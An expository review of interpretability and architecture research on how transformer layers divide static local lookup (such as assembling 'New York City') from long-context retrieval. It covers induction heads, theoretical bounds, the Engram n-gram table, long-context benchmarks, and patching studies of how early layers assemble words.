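# How transformer layers divide work between local pattern lookup and long-context reasoning

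## The question, and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Those layers do short-range work, which uses only the last few tokens, and long-range work, which can use tokens thousands of positions back. Researchers disagree about how a trained model divides this work among its layers, and about whether a component that needs less computation could take over the short-range work and so improve the long-range work.

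Suppose a model is reading a trial transcript and has reached the words "The witness told the court in New York City that the getaway car was". The right next word is "green", but the colour is mentioned only in a police statement eight thousand tokens earlier. At "City", the model has to combine three adjacent tokens into the name of one place. Those tokens mean the same place in nearly every text, so a model could learn the combination in training and reuse it. At "was", the model has to retrieve the colour from the police statement. It could not have learned the colour in training, because that detail is specific to this trial.

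### What the layers do with the sentence

Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token in training. It then keeps a running vector at each position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so the vector at "City" halfway through the layers is the sum of the original vector for "City" and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers would still learn the odds of each token given the one before it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". But it would make the same prediction after the "City" of "New York City" as after the "City" of "Salt Lake City", because no information moves between positions.

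Attention heads do the moving. A head working at position $i$ compares a query vector $q_i$, computed from the residual stream there, with a key vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It turns the scores into weights and copies over a weighted mix of value vectors $v_j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

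Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that writes the mix back into the residual stream. The weights at each position sum to one, so a head that puts 0.9 of its weight on "York" while processing "City" has 0.1 left for the rest of the transcript. This is the most concrete sense in which local work could use up attention. But each position has its own set of weights, so the same head could attend one token back from "City" and eight thousand back from "was". Its local work interferes with its long-range work only if training has specialised its matrices for the short-range pattern.

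A feed-forward layer follows the heads and transforms each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports the common view that this layer acts as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the vector and the second writes out the information associated with them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical circuit that combines heads and feed-forward layers to complete the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize". A previous-token head (one that copies from the token just before) brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Recognizing "New York City" would require fetching one more token. Even this simplified circuit needs a head and a neuron in two successive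 layers, and any step that uses the completed name has to come after them.

At "was", the model needs an attention head that matches by content, with a query that fits the position in the police statement where the colour appears. This works only if earlier layers have already marked that position as being about the car. Retrieving the colour therefore depends on local processing done eight thousand tokens earlier, so a model cannot simply drop one to do more of the other.

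Many large models replace the single feed-forward block of a layer with a mixture of experts (MoE), which has many feed-forward blocks and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. In the baseline MoE model from *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the router picks 6 of 72 experts per token, and two more experts process every token. The model has 26.7 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for any one token. This design lets a model store more with little extra computation per token, but each chosen expert still has to compute its output, and the router can't pick experts until the layers below have produced the vector it takes as input.

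A lookup table avoids both steps. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, here usually the two or three that end at the current position. At "City", for example, these are "York City" and "New York City". An n-gram table stores learned vectors, uses the last few tokens as an address, and adds the vectors it retrieves to the residual stream. Because the address depends only on those tokens, the lookup needs no attention and no earlier layer. The present debate began with one such table, Engram, which Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University published in January 2026. They argue that a transformer without a table has to "simulate retrieval through computation", which uses early layers that could have done something harder.

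### Local is one thing, static another

"New York City" is local because all the evidence lies within three tokens, and static because the answer is the same in every context. The two properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

Adjacent words can depend on distant context for their meaning, and a fixed association can link words that are far apart. "Princess of Wales" is a fixed title, but whether it refers to Diana or Catherine depends on the year the text is about. Pronouns and words with several senses also often depend on the rest of the page. If a letter opens with "Dear Sir", "faithfully" is more likely to follow "Yours", however long the letter is. Elhage and colleagues found that a model with a single layer of attention and no feed-forward part consists largely of rules like this, which they call skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram raises the odds of token C when the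 current token is B and token A occurred somewhere earlier. A table indexed by the last two or three tokens cannot express the "Yours faithfully" rule, and for "Princess of Wales" it can only return the same vector in every text.

A table can therefore plausibly replace only the overlap, static local lookup, which is retrieving what a short token sequence nearly always means, whatever the wider context. Measurements often cover something broader. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured how much attention each layer pays to the previous five tokens and found more of it in early layers. This shows where the local work is, but attention distance can't show how much of that work is static. Cheng and colleagues also mix the two categories in their abstract, where the table relieves early layers of "static reconstruction" and, one sentence later, takes over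 "local dependencies", a much larger category.

### Instruments for looking inside a model

Probing trains a small classifier, usually linear, to predict some property from a frozen model's internal vectors. For example, one could test at which layer a probe can identify the place as New York from the vector at "City". A high score shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but the model may not use it.

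The logit lens applies the model's last steps directly to the vector from a middle layer, without any training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes these steps as the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, which converts a vector into scores for the next token. The result is roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. But a layer can do useful work without changing that prediction. Lad and colleagues found a long stretch of early and middle layers in which the logit lens shows very little progress, although earlier probing studies had found the vectors there growing steadily richer.

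Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares layers, including layers of different models. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, run the same $n$ examples through both layers, measure how alike each pair of examples is within each layer, and then compare the two patterns of likeness. With the vectors of one layer as the rows of a matrix $X$, those of the other as the rows of $Y$, and all columns centred on zero, the linear version is

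$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of vectors leaves it unchanged. A high value means that the two layers group the examples alike. How each layer arrived at that grouping, and what the rest of the model does with it, stays open.

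Ablation means removing a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measuring how much worse the model performs. Lad and colleagues deleted whole layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. A small drop in performance is weak evidence that a component was unused. Heimersheim and Nanda point, for example, to backup heads, which become active when another head is missing and, in one study, replaced about 70 percent of the missing head's effect.

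Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts and copies one component's output from one run into the other. In the invented circuit above, the intact prompt is "Nobel Peace" and the corrupted prompt is random words. Copying the neuron's output from the intact run into the corrupted one restores "Prize", and no other component's output does so alone. Copying in the opposite direction shows which components the prediction needs, which are the neuron, the vectors for both words, and the previous-token head. An experimenter who only tried to restore "Prize" would miss the head, which matters because the argument about local lookup concerns heads.

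Zhang and colleagues rate ablation and patching as strong evidence of cause, probing as weak evidence, and the logit lens as only correlational. CKA, like the logit lens, involves no intervention. This matters because Cheng and colleagues use both methods to argue that a table increases effective depth, the number of layers' worth of useful processing a model has done by a given layer.

### Tests of long-context performance

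In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the experimenter hides a short statement, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks the model for it at the end. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turned this test into a family of synthetic tasks of adjustable length. *ChampionKV* (2026), a paper on compressing what attention keeps in memory, still runs eleven of them. A typical needle gives 12345 as the "special magic number" for some key word. The single-key form has one needle. The multi-key form adds needles with other keys as distractors, and in the hardest version distractors fill the whole haystack. In the multi-value form, one key has several numbers, and the model must return them all. In the multi-query form, the model must return the numbers for several keys.

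Variable tracking replaces the single fact with a chain of assignments. The text sets X1 to 12345, much later sets X2 equal to X1, and later still sets X3 equal to X2. The model has to name every variable that holds 12345. In the two word-frequency tasks, the model gets a long list of words and must find the ones that occur most often, so the answer depends on the whole input. In common-word extraction, a fixed set of words, typically ten, occurs more often than the others, and the number of rarer words grows with the length of the list. In frequent-word extraction, the frequencies fall steeply by rank, and the model must return the top three words.

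These forms differ greatly in difficulty. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models of the time, all advertised as handling at least 32,000 tokens. Nearly all were close to perfect on the plain needle test, but only half stayed above the passing mark across the full set at 32,000 tokens. Because the text is synthetic, a model can hardly answer from memorised facts. The drawback for the present question is that the sentence carrying each needle is a stock phrase, repeated word for word, so a model that recognises short patterns better might score higher without searching any better.

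LongPPL works on ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, where the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it; lower is better. Averaged over a whole document, it says little about distant context, because most tokens do not need any. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, therefore score only the tokens that do. To find them, a separate reference model predicts each token twice, with the full context and with a short stretch of recent text. In the version of Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, the short stretch is 4,000 tokens long, and a token $x_t$ counts as a key token if

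$$\ell_{\text{short}}(x_t) - \ell_{\text{full}}(x_t) > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{\text{full}}(x_t) < 2$$

where $\ell$ is the reference model's loss. With natural logarithms, the distant text must multiply the token's probability by more than $e^2$, about 7.4, and the token must end up with a probability above roughly 0.14. In the trial transcript "green" would probably qualify. "City" would not, since "New York" is enough to predict it. LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test on the key tokens alone.

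Fang and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of tokens in a collection of government reports gained this much from distant context. Across models, LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, while ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with them. But LongPPL can jump wildly on texts with few key tokens, so *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips texts with fewer than ten. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also argues that perplexity itself tends to favour less confident models, especially on long inputs. Choosing better tokens does not fix this. Training loss is not a substitute either, because in *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) neither pre-training loss nor long-context training loss tracked long-context ability well. Two models with equal loss can therefore differ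 at long range for reasons unrelated to a lookup table.

### Three claims

The case that Cheng and colleagues make for Engram contains three claims:

1. Early layers and many attention heads spend capacity on static local lookup.
2. A lookup table can take that work over, so that the layers largely stop doing it.
3. The capacity this frees is what improves long-context performance.

Each claim presupposes the one before it but can be true even if the next is false. A model might use several layers to assemble names and continue to do so after it gets a table. The heads that join "New" to "York" may also do local work that depends on context, which a table cannot do, and training would then tend to preserve them. Or the table might free capacity in the early layers, but training might use it for short-range work, such as grammar, or for storing more facts. Long-context scores could still rise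 in that case, because the model might be better at prediction in general or the table might make the needle sentences easier to recognise.

Each claim also needs different evidence. Probes, ablation and patching in an ordinary model can show that the lookup work exists and roughly which heads and layers it occupies. Showing that a table takes over this work requires training matched models with and without a table and looking for the work in both. The causal claim, that the freed heads and layers improve long-context performance, is the hardest to establish, because changed early layers and higher long-context scores don't favor it over the alternatives. The direct test would keep the table, stop the model from using the freed heads and layers for anything else, and check whether the gain disappears.

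## Theory and small models: what a local lookup costs in layers and heads

Researchers can work out in full how short-range and long-range work fit together in small transformers. The case they know best is the continuation of a repeated pattern. If a trial transcript mentions "Detective Okafor" once and the model reaches "Detective" again thousands of tokens later, "Okafor" is a good guess for the next token, though nothing in training could have taught it. Elhage and colleagues found that models with two attention layers and no feed-forward part make such guesses with a pair of heads in sequence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for the same pair in 34 transformers during training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

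### A search in two steps

In the pattern "A B … A", the first A is at position $i$, B is at position $i+1$, and the second A is at the current position $T$. To predict B, a head at $T$ should attend to position $i+1$ and copy B. But the head has only A to search with, and position $i+1$ holds only B, so the search leads to position $i$, where the head can copy only A.

The pair of heads solves this in two steps:

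1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at position $i+1$ attends to position $i$ and adds a vector meaning "preceded by A" to the residual stream. Position $i+1$ now holds both B and the fact that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at $T$ turns A into a query. Its keys come from the "preceded by" part of each position, so the query fits the key at $i+1$. The head attends there and copies B into the prediction.

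Researchers detect these heads by giving the model a run of random tokens followed by the same run again. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) scores each head by the average attention it gives, from each token in the repeat, to the token that followed that token's first occurrence. A head that scores above 0.3 counts as an induction head; chance would give about 0.008. Memorised phrases don't help with random tokens, so a high score means the head follows a general rule.

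Like the search for the colour of the getaway car, this one depends on local work done thousands of tokens earlier, here at "Okafor".

### Why one small layer is not enough

With a single layer, the key at position $i+1$ comes from B and its position alone, so the attention score cannot depend on the A at position $i$. Induction heads never formed in the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In deeper models this measure jumped from less than 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) to about 0.4 early in training, just as induction heads appeared, while in the one-layer models it never improved much.

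Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit on size. If one layer with $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits per number solves the task on sequences of length $n$, then for some constant $C$

$$h\,m\,p \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

The proof uses a two-player game. Alice has $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and Bob has an index $i^*$. Alice may send Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at his index. She doesn't know his index, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. Together they encode their inputs as the sequence $e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$, in which Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e$ to 0. At the final "?", a transformer that solves the induction task outputs the token that followed the earlier "?", which is Bob's bit.

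In a single layer, each head's output at the final position is a weighted average, and each earlier token contributes a term that depends only on that token and its position. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her tokens, and Bob the terms for his. For each head, she only has to send him her average and her total weight, which takes about $Cmp$ bits. If the layer solved the task, Alice and Bob could use $Chmp$ bits to solve a communication problem that requires $k$ bits. Since $n = 2k+1$, the bound follows. Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads and a constant vector size, and only the precision has to grow, with the logarithm of $n$.

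Models of practical size easily meet the bound. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers, which at 16 bits gives a product of about 147,000. For its context of 1,024 tokens, the theorem requires at most about 500. So the proof does not rule out one layer of a real model doing the task by some brute-force encoding, though training did not produce such a solution in the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues. The proof also assumes that every position enters the layer with a vector for its own token only, and this assumption matters more for lookup tables than the bound does.

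### One step instead of two

Drop that assumption and give each position a vector for its last two tokens. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, use such an input to simplify a proof:

$$x_j = E(z_j) + P(z_{j-1})$$

Here $z_j$ is the token at position $j$, $E$ is the usual embedding, and $P$ is a separate embedding for the token before. Suppose that all these vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. An attention head can then use the matrix $W = \beta \sum_a E(a)P(a)^\top$ to compare the current position with every earlier one, and the score becomes

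$$x_T^\top W x_j \;=\; \begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } z_{j-1} = z_T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In "A B … A", the position of B holds $E(B) + P(A)$, and the current position holds $E(A)$ plus a term that $W$ removes from the score. The attention score between the two positions is $\beta$. When $\beta$ is large, the head puts nearly all its weight on B, reads the $E(B)$ part and predicts B, all in one layer. The game of Alice and Bob also no longer yields a limit, because neither player can add up the terms alone when the vector at each of Alice's tokens also contains the preceding token, which belongs to Bob.

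Olsson and colleagues tested much the same idea in training. They let each head mix the key at each position with the key at the previous position, in a learned proportion. One-layer models gained in-context learning that they lacked without these "smeared keys", and models with two or more layers gained it earlier. *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (2024) proves that a single layer with short convolutions in its queries, keys and values can solve a related recall task.

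An n-gram table could supply the same ingredient, though less dependably. In Engram, Cheng and colleagues apply several hash functions to the last two or three tokens. Each function selects a row from a fixed-size table, and the selected rows are concatenated to form the vector for that position. This addressing does not make the vectors for "Detective Okafor" and "Detective Lindqvist" similar. For a later head to match on "Detective", training would have to write a common component into the rows of every pair that starts with that word. It can do this for pairs that are frequent in the training text, but a pair that never occurred there maps to rows shaped by whatever other pairs share the address. Smeared keys also work for unseen pairs, because they reuse the previous token's own key.

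Where the shortcut does work, it improves retrieval even if it frees no head. The extra information in the keys lets the induction head find its match, whether or not the previous-token heads change what they do. Higher scores on needle tests therefore don't show that the table has taken over any head's work. The shortcut can also make a head redundant, and training might then put that head to other use, but the improvement in matching doesn't depend on this.

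Two-token vectors at the input also save little depth. Previous-token heads work on all positions at once, so a model needs their step only once per text. In variable tracking, each link of the chain may require another search that starts from the previous result, and two-token vectors don't shorten that sequence of searches.

### In what sense attention is scarce

The other way a table could help is by relieving attention itself, since a head's weights have to sum to one. Suppose one distant token is relevant and scores $s$, while 32,767 others score zero. The share of the relevant token is

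$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 32{,}767},$$

and it reaches one half when $s = \ln 32{,}767 \approx 10.4$. Now let an adjacent token score 10.4 as well. The denominator grows from two equal parts to three, and the distant token's share falls from a half to a third.

Raising $s$ by $\ln 2$, about 0.7, restores the weight to one half even with the neighbour in place. Increasing the length reduces the weight far more than adding one neighbour does. A score of 6.9 is enough for half the weight among 1,000 positions, but only 3 percent among 32,768. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that if scores stay within fixed limits, the weight on any one of $n$ items must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as $n$ grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) avoids this by replacing softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight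 of exactly zero.

Engineers can also multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which widens the gap between a match and the other tokens as the text gets longer. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) tried this on a full-attention model at 16,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 92 to 98 percent on needle tests with several keys, but only from 17 to 19 percent on variable tracking. Spread-out attention was evidently part of why the model had trouble picking one needle from many, but it hardly explains why the model failed to follow a chain. If a lookup table worked mainly by leaving more attention weight for distant tokens, we would expect it to also bring large gains on needle tests with several keys and small gains on chains.

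Local work in one head doesn't reduce the attention weight available to another, because each head has its own softmax. If one head puts all its weight on the previous token, another head in the same layer still has its full weight for the rest of the transcript. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, and large models have many more, including retrieval heads that copy relevant content from far back. A nearby token competes with a distant match only if the same head, at the same position, scores both highly, and training can avoid that by giving the two jobs to different heads. A model can still run short of heads, or of layers in which to use them one after another, so the burden of local work depends on how many of each it needs.

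### What it takes to gather the last few tokens

An n-gram model does only local lookup, since it predicts each token from just the $n-1$ tokens before it. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that a transformer can reproduce any such model exactly. If the model uses the last three tokens, the transformer can use one layer with three heads, each attending to one position. It can also use three layers with one head each, which pass tokens forward one position at a time. A single layer with one head is enough if the head packs the three tokens and their positions into one vector, but decoding that vector takes a more elaborate feed-forward network. The proofs assume hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or, for the version with several heads, a sparse form of attention that can give positions zero weight.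 With ordinary softmax attention, the transformer can only approximate the n-gram model.

In these constructions, storing what follows each combination of tokens takes more resources than gathering the tokens. Svete and Cotterell give every possible history a separate entry, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion histories of length three. A trained model compresses this drastically, as does Engram when it lets unrelated n-grams share rows. But given these numbers, a table probably reduces what the model must store more than it reduces the work attention must do.

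Researchers study how models pick up patterns from context using Markov chains, random sequences in which the last $k$ symbols determine the odds of the next. Each sequence has new odds, so the model can't memorise them and has to find earlier places where the same $k$ symbols occurred and count what came after. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can represent this procedure for any $k$. Earlier constructions needed either $k$ heads or a third layer. The first-layer head mixes the preceding $k$ tokens in proportions that are powers of three. For $k=3$, it gives the previous token about 8 percent of the weight, the one before it 23 percent and the one before that 69 percent. Because no two combinations of distinct powers of three have the same sum, the mix identifies which token was in which position, even when a token repeats. A feed-forward layer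 then computes the corresponding mix for the tokens up to and including the current one, and the second head attends to the positions whose mixes match. A model trained on chains with $k=3$ showed this pattern, with first-layer weights that grew over the three preceding tokens and vanished beyond them.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, gave the first layer $k$ heads, each of which copies the token from one fixed distance. The head in the second layer then compares contexts. For each earlier position $s$, let $c_s$ be the number of places at which the $k$ tokens before it agree with the latest $k$ tokens. In its simplest form, the circuit predicts symbol $v$ with probability

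$$\frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s = v} e^{\beta c_s}}{\sum_{s} e^{\beta c_s}}.$$

With a very large $\beta$, only exact matches count. With $k=2$ and a moderate $\beta$ of 3, an exact match has a weight of about 403, a half match about 20, and a complete mismatch 1. The circuit therefore relies on partial matches when exact ones are rare, much as older statistical language models were designed to do. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on chains with $k=2$ and five symbols, and the models developed this circuit, with one first-layer head attending one token back and the other two tokens back.

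So when only one head was available, it learned to gather three tokens, and when two were available, each learned to gather one. The tasks were not identical and both models were tiny, but the comparison is a reason to be careful when interpreting head counts. A large model with dozens of previous-token heads may have them because heads were plentiful, and might do the same work with far fewer. Svete and Cotterell make the related point that no single arrangement of heads identifies an n-gram model, so inspecting heads one at a time can be misleading.

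### Where fixed associations end up

Markov chains with new transition probabilities for every sequence give a model no static knowledge to learn, but Chen and colleagues built a task that includes some. Each sequence of 256 characters contains a trigger. Half the time, the character after the trigger is an answer specific to that sequence, and half the time it is a noise character that is the same in every sequence. The same choice arises in English after "John gave a book to", where "the" is a safe continuation in almost any text, but "Mary" may be better if she has just been mentioned.

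A trained two-layer transformer predicted the noise character about half the time, as it should given its training data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second layer's feed-forward block, the model gave the sequence's own answer with a probability of about 0.98. The attention head in that layer had learned to attend to the answer and ignore the noise, while the feed-forward block had stored the fixed link from trigger to noise. In their analysis of a simplified model, the feed-forward part learns this link before attention can. At the start of training, the feed-forward weights get a clear signal about the noise character from few examples, while the signal for the attention weights is weaker by a factor of about the vocabulary size.

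They also trained models without feed-forward blocks, and in these the attention layer's value matrix also stored the noise, in a separate subspace. Among small-model results, this is the closest to Cheng and colleagues' proposal that attention in large models stores static associations when the model has no better place for them, and stores fewer once a more efficient store is available. But an ordinary transformer already has such a store in its feed-forward layers, so a lookup table would first take over work from those layers. It is an open question how much static work remains in attention for the table to take over.

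Chen and colleagues then tested larger models, replacing a feed-forward weight matrix with an approximation that has far fewer independent directions. Given "Madrid is located in", the language model Pythia-1B originally assigned "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.08. After the replacement, "the" fell to 0.03 and "Spain" rose to 0.30. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the effect depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. The accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 rose from 56.0 to 66.1 percent with one example and from 72.2 to 74.4 percent with two, but fell from 82.7 to 82.3 percent with the standard eight. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B gained around a point with one or two examples and lost two to three points with eight.

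Chen and colleagues did not retrain the models after the cut, so these gains did not come from heads or layers using freed capacity for new work. Two parts of the network were promoting different next words, and the cut weakened one of them enough for the other to determine the output. A lookup table would not obviously help here, since a table that had learned to predict "the" after "located in" would promote the same wrong word unless another part of the model suppressed it. The lower performance with eight examples suggests that the trimmed weights also did something useful.

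### From toy tasks to large models

Olsson and colleagues consider their causal evidence strong for small models without feed-forward layers, where removing induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. They did not run this test on large models, so the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there is mainly correlational.

They also found that heads in a model with 13 billion parameters match on more than literal tokens. One head that scored as an induction head on random text also followed a passage across English, French and German, attending to the word in one language that corresponded to the next word in another. In a test with short invented lines built from templates, another head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines that fit the same template. Such matches require keys that encode the meaning or category of what came before,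 which a table addressed by exact tokens cannot supply by itself. The table should help most where the wording repeats exactly, as in the stock sentences that contain RULER's needles, and less in ordinary prose, where the police statement and the witness may describe the same car in different words.

Toy tasks also leave out another part of local work, which is attaching knowledge to a group of tokens. In a Markov chain with five symbols, there is nothing to know about a pair except which symbol came before the other. "New York City" names a place with a mayor, a subway and a location, and the model has to attach this knowledge to the three tokens after gathering them. One head in one layer can gather the tokens, but experiments on Markov chains cannot measure how many more layers a large model takes to attach the knowledge.

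## Reading and patching hidden states: how early layers assemble words and names

A large model needs several layers to attach knowledge to a name in its input. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) traced this for the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open model with 40 layers. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model can combine the whole name only at its last token, "Wales". The researchers therefore needed a way to turn the residual stream at that token into words.

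They used the model itself, giving it a second prompt that lists a few other names, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder, "x". While the model processed this prompt, they replaced the vector at "x" with the vector at "Wales" from the same layer of the first run. They then let the model continue the text, so that it would describe what the vector stood for.

| Layer | Description the model generated | What it reflects |
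|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | "Wales" |
| 3 | A country in Europe | "Wales" |
| 4 | A title of ruling queens and queens consort | "Princess of Wales", no particular person |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | "Princess of Wales", no particular person |
| 6 | Diana (1961–1997), first wife of Prince Charles | The full name |

The second prompt doesn't contain the word "Diana", so the vector had probably picked it up by layer 6. The model could also have guessed the best-known Princess of Wales from the title alone, and a run with "Catherine, Princess of Wales" would help to rule that out. The dates and the marriage are weaker evidence of what the vector held at layer 6. After the swap, the model applies its remaining 34 layers to the vector, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that these layers can add information, so the model may have retrieved those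 facts later.

This is one example, chosen as an illustration, and the figure of six layers depends on the name and the method. The same researchers also ran 400 names, half very popular and half obscure, through the first ten layers and compared the generated descriptions with Wikipedia's. The similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and was much lower for obscure names. They suspect that the fall is partly an artefact, because the text generated after "x" can still attend to what the placeholder held in lower layers. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, always inserted the vector at the first layer of the second run, and found that a 40-layer model typically resolved names before layer 20.

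Cheng and colleagues cite the Diana example in support of Engram. But at "Wales", Engram's table could supply at most "Princess of Wales", which Vicuna had reached by layer 4, and attention would still have to retrieve "Diana".

### From pieces to words

Researchers call this joining of pieces into one representation "detokenization." Lad and colleagues hypothesized that it is the first of four stages in how language models generally work. In their account, the model then builds richer features from the context, turns these into candidates for the next token, and sharpens the prediction in the last layers by suppressing leftover features. Their main evidence came from deleting and swapping layers. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, and a model without its first layer spread its predictions over very many tokens.

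Deleting a layer is a crude causal test. Without the first layer, every later layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training, so the collapse is weak evidence about words and names in particular. Lad and colleagues see the first layer as more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. They also caution that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that particular kinds of token may progress through them differently.

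Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested the first stage more directly, mostly in Meta's 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They split words that are normally a single token, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". In more than 80 percent of cases, the vector at the last piece was, by layer 15, closer to the full word's embedding than to any other token's. Words that always take several tokens have no such embedding, so they inserted the last token's vector into a prompt to repeat the word. This worked for 64 percent of words at the best layers, 5 to 7, and failed at every layer for 23 percent.

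For words with endings such as "-ing", they then removed the feed-forward outputs that resembled the full word, which occurred in about 5 percent of layers. The share of words they could recover from the last piece fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random feed-forward outputs had little effect. They also had the model name the capital of a country whose name they had split in two. Accuracy was 88 percent with the model intact, 74 percent after random removals and 41 percent after the targeted ones. The feed-forward blocks therefore help assemble the word, and the model uses the assembled word afterwards.

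The evidence on what attention does in these experiments is correlational. In two-token words, the second token attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and then up to 90 percent less. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a matching change in the vectors. They trained linear probes to read the current token and its neighbours from the vector at each position. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, the probes quickly lost this ability in the early layers, as if the model had replaced "Star" and "Wars" with one representation of the film. But a probe can also fail because the model has re-encoded a token in a form the probe cannot read. The results also varied widely between models when Feucht and colleagues used the loss to list the units a model treats as words. With the same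 Wikipedia articles, 45 percent of the sequences they recovered from Llama 2 7B were multi-token words or names, compared with 5 percent of those from Llama 3 8B.

### The word factory

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, June 2026) gives the most detailed causal account. Busigin and Pinter also split single-token words, so that they can compare the result with the intact word. Llama 2 7B makes nearly the same predictions after "ad" and "vanced" as after "advanced". But after "advance" and "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter score each split by the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece in the second-to-last layer and the vector for the intact word. Splits in the top fifth by this score led to the same most likely next token as the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared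 with 24 percent for those in the bottom fifth.

They then paired working and failing splits that share one piece:

- "po" + "or" works and "err" + "or" fails. The last piece is the same, so the feed-forward block gets the same local input in both runs. Any difference must come from what attention brings over from the first piece.
- "fo" + "lder" works and "fo" + "od" fails. The first piece is the same, so attention brings over nearly the same information. The difference must arise mainly in how the feed-forward block combines it with the last piece.

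In each pair they copied one component's output from the working run into the failing run, and checked whether the vector moved towards the working word. With $c$ as the similarity to the intact working word, such as "poor", the result is

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failing}}}{c_{\text{working}} - c_{\text{failing}}},$$

where $c_{\text{failing}}$ was about 0.43 and $c_{\text{working}}$ about 0.95. They count layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the second layer.

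For pairs like "poor" and "error", copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53 percent of the gap, more than copying any other single component. For pairs like "folder" and "food", the same patch closed 1 percent, while copying the feed-forward output of layer 1 closed 53 percent. The patches also changed the model's predictions. The attention patch raised agreement with the working word's most likely next token from 3.5 to 27.6 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for a working split. A patch from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9 percent.

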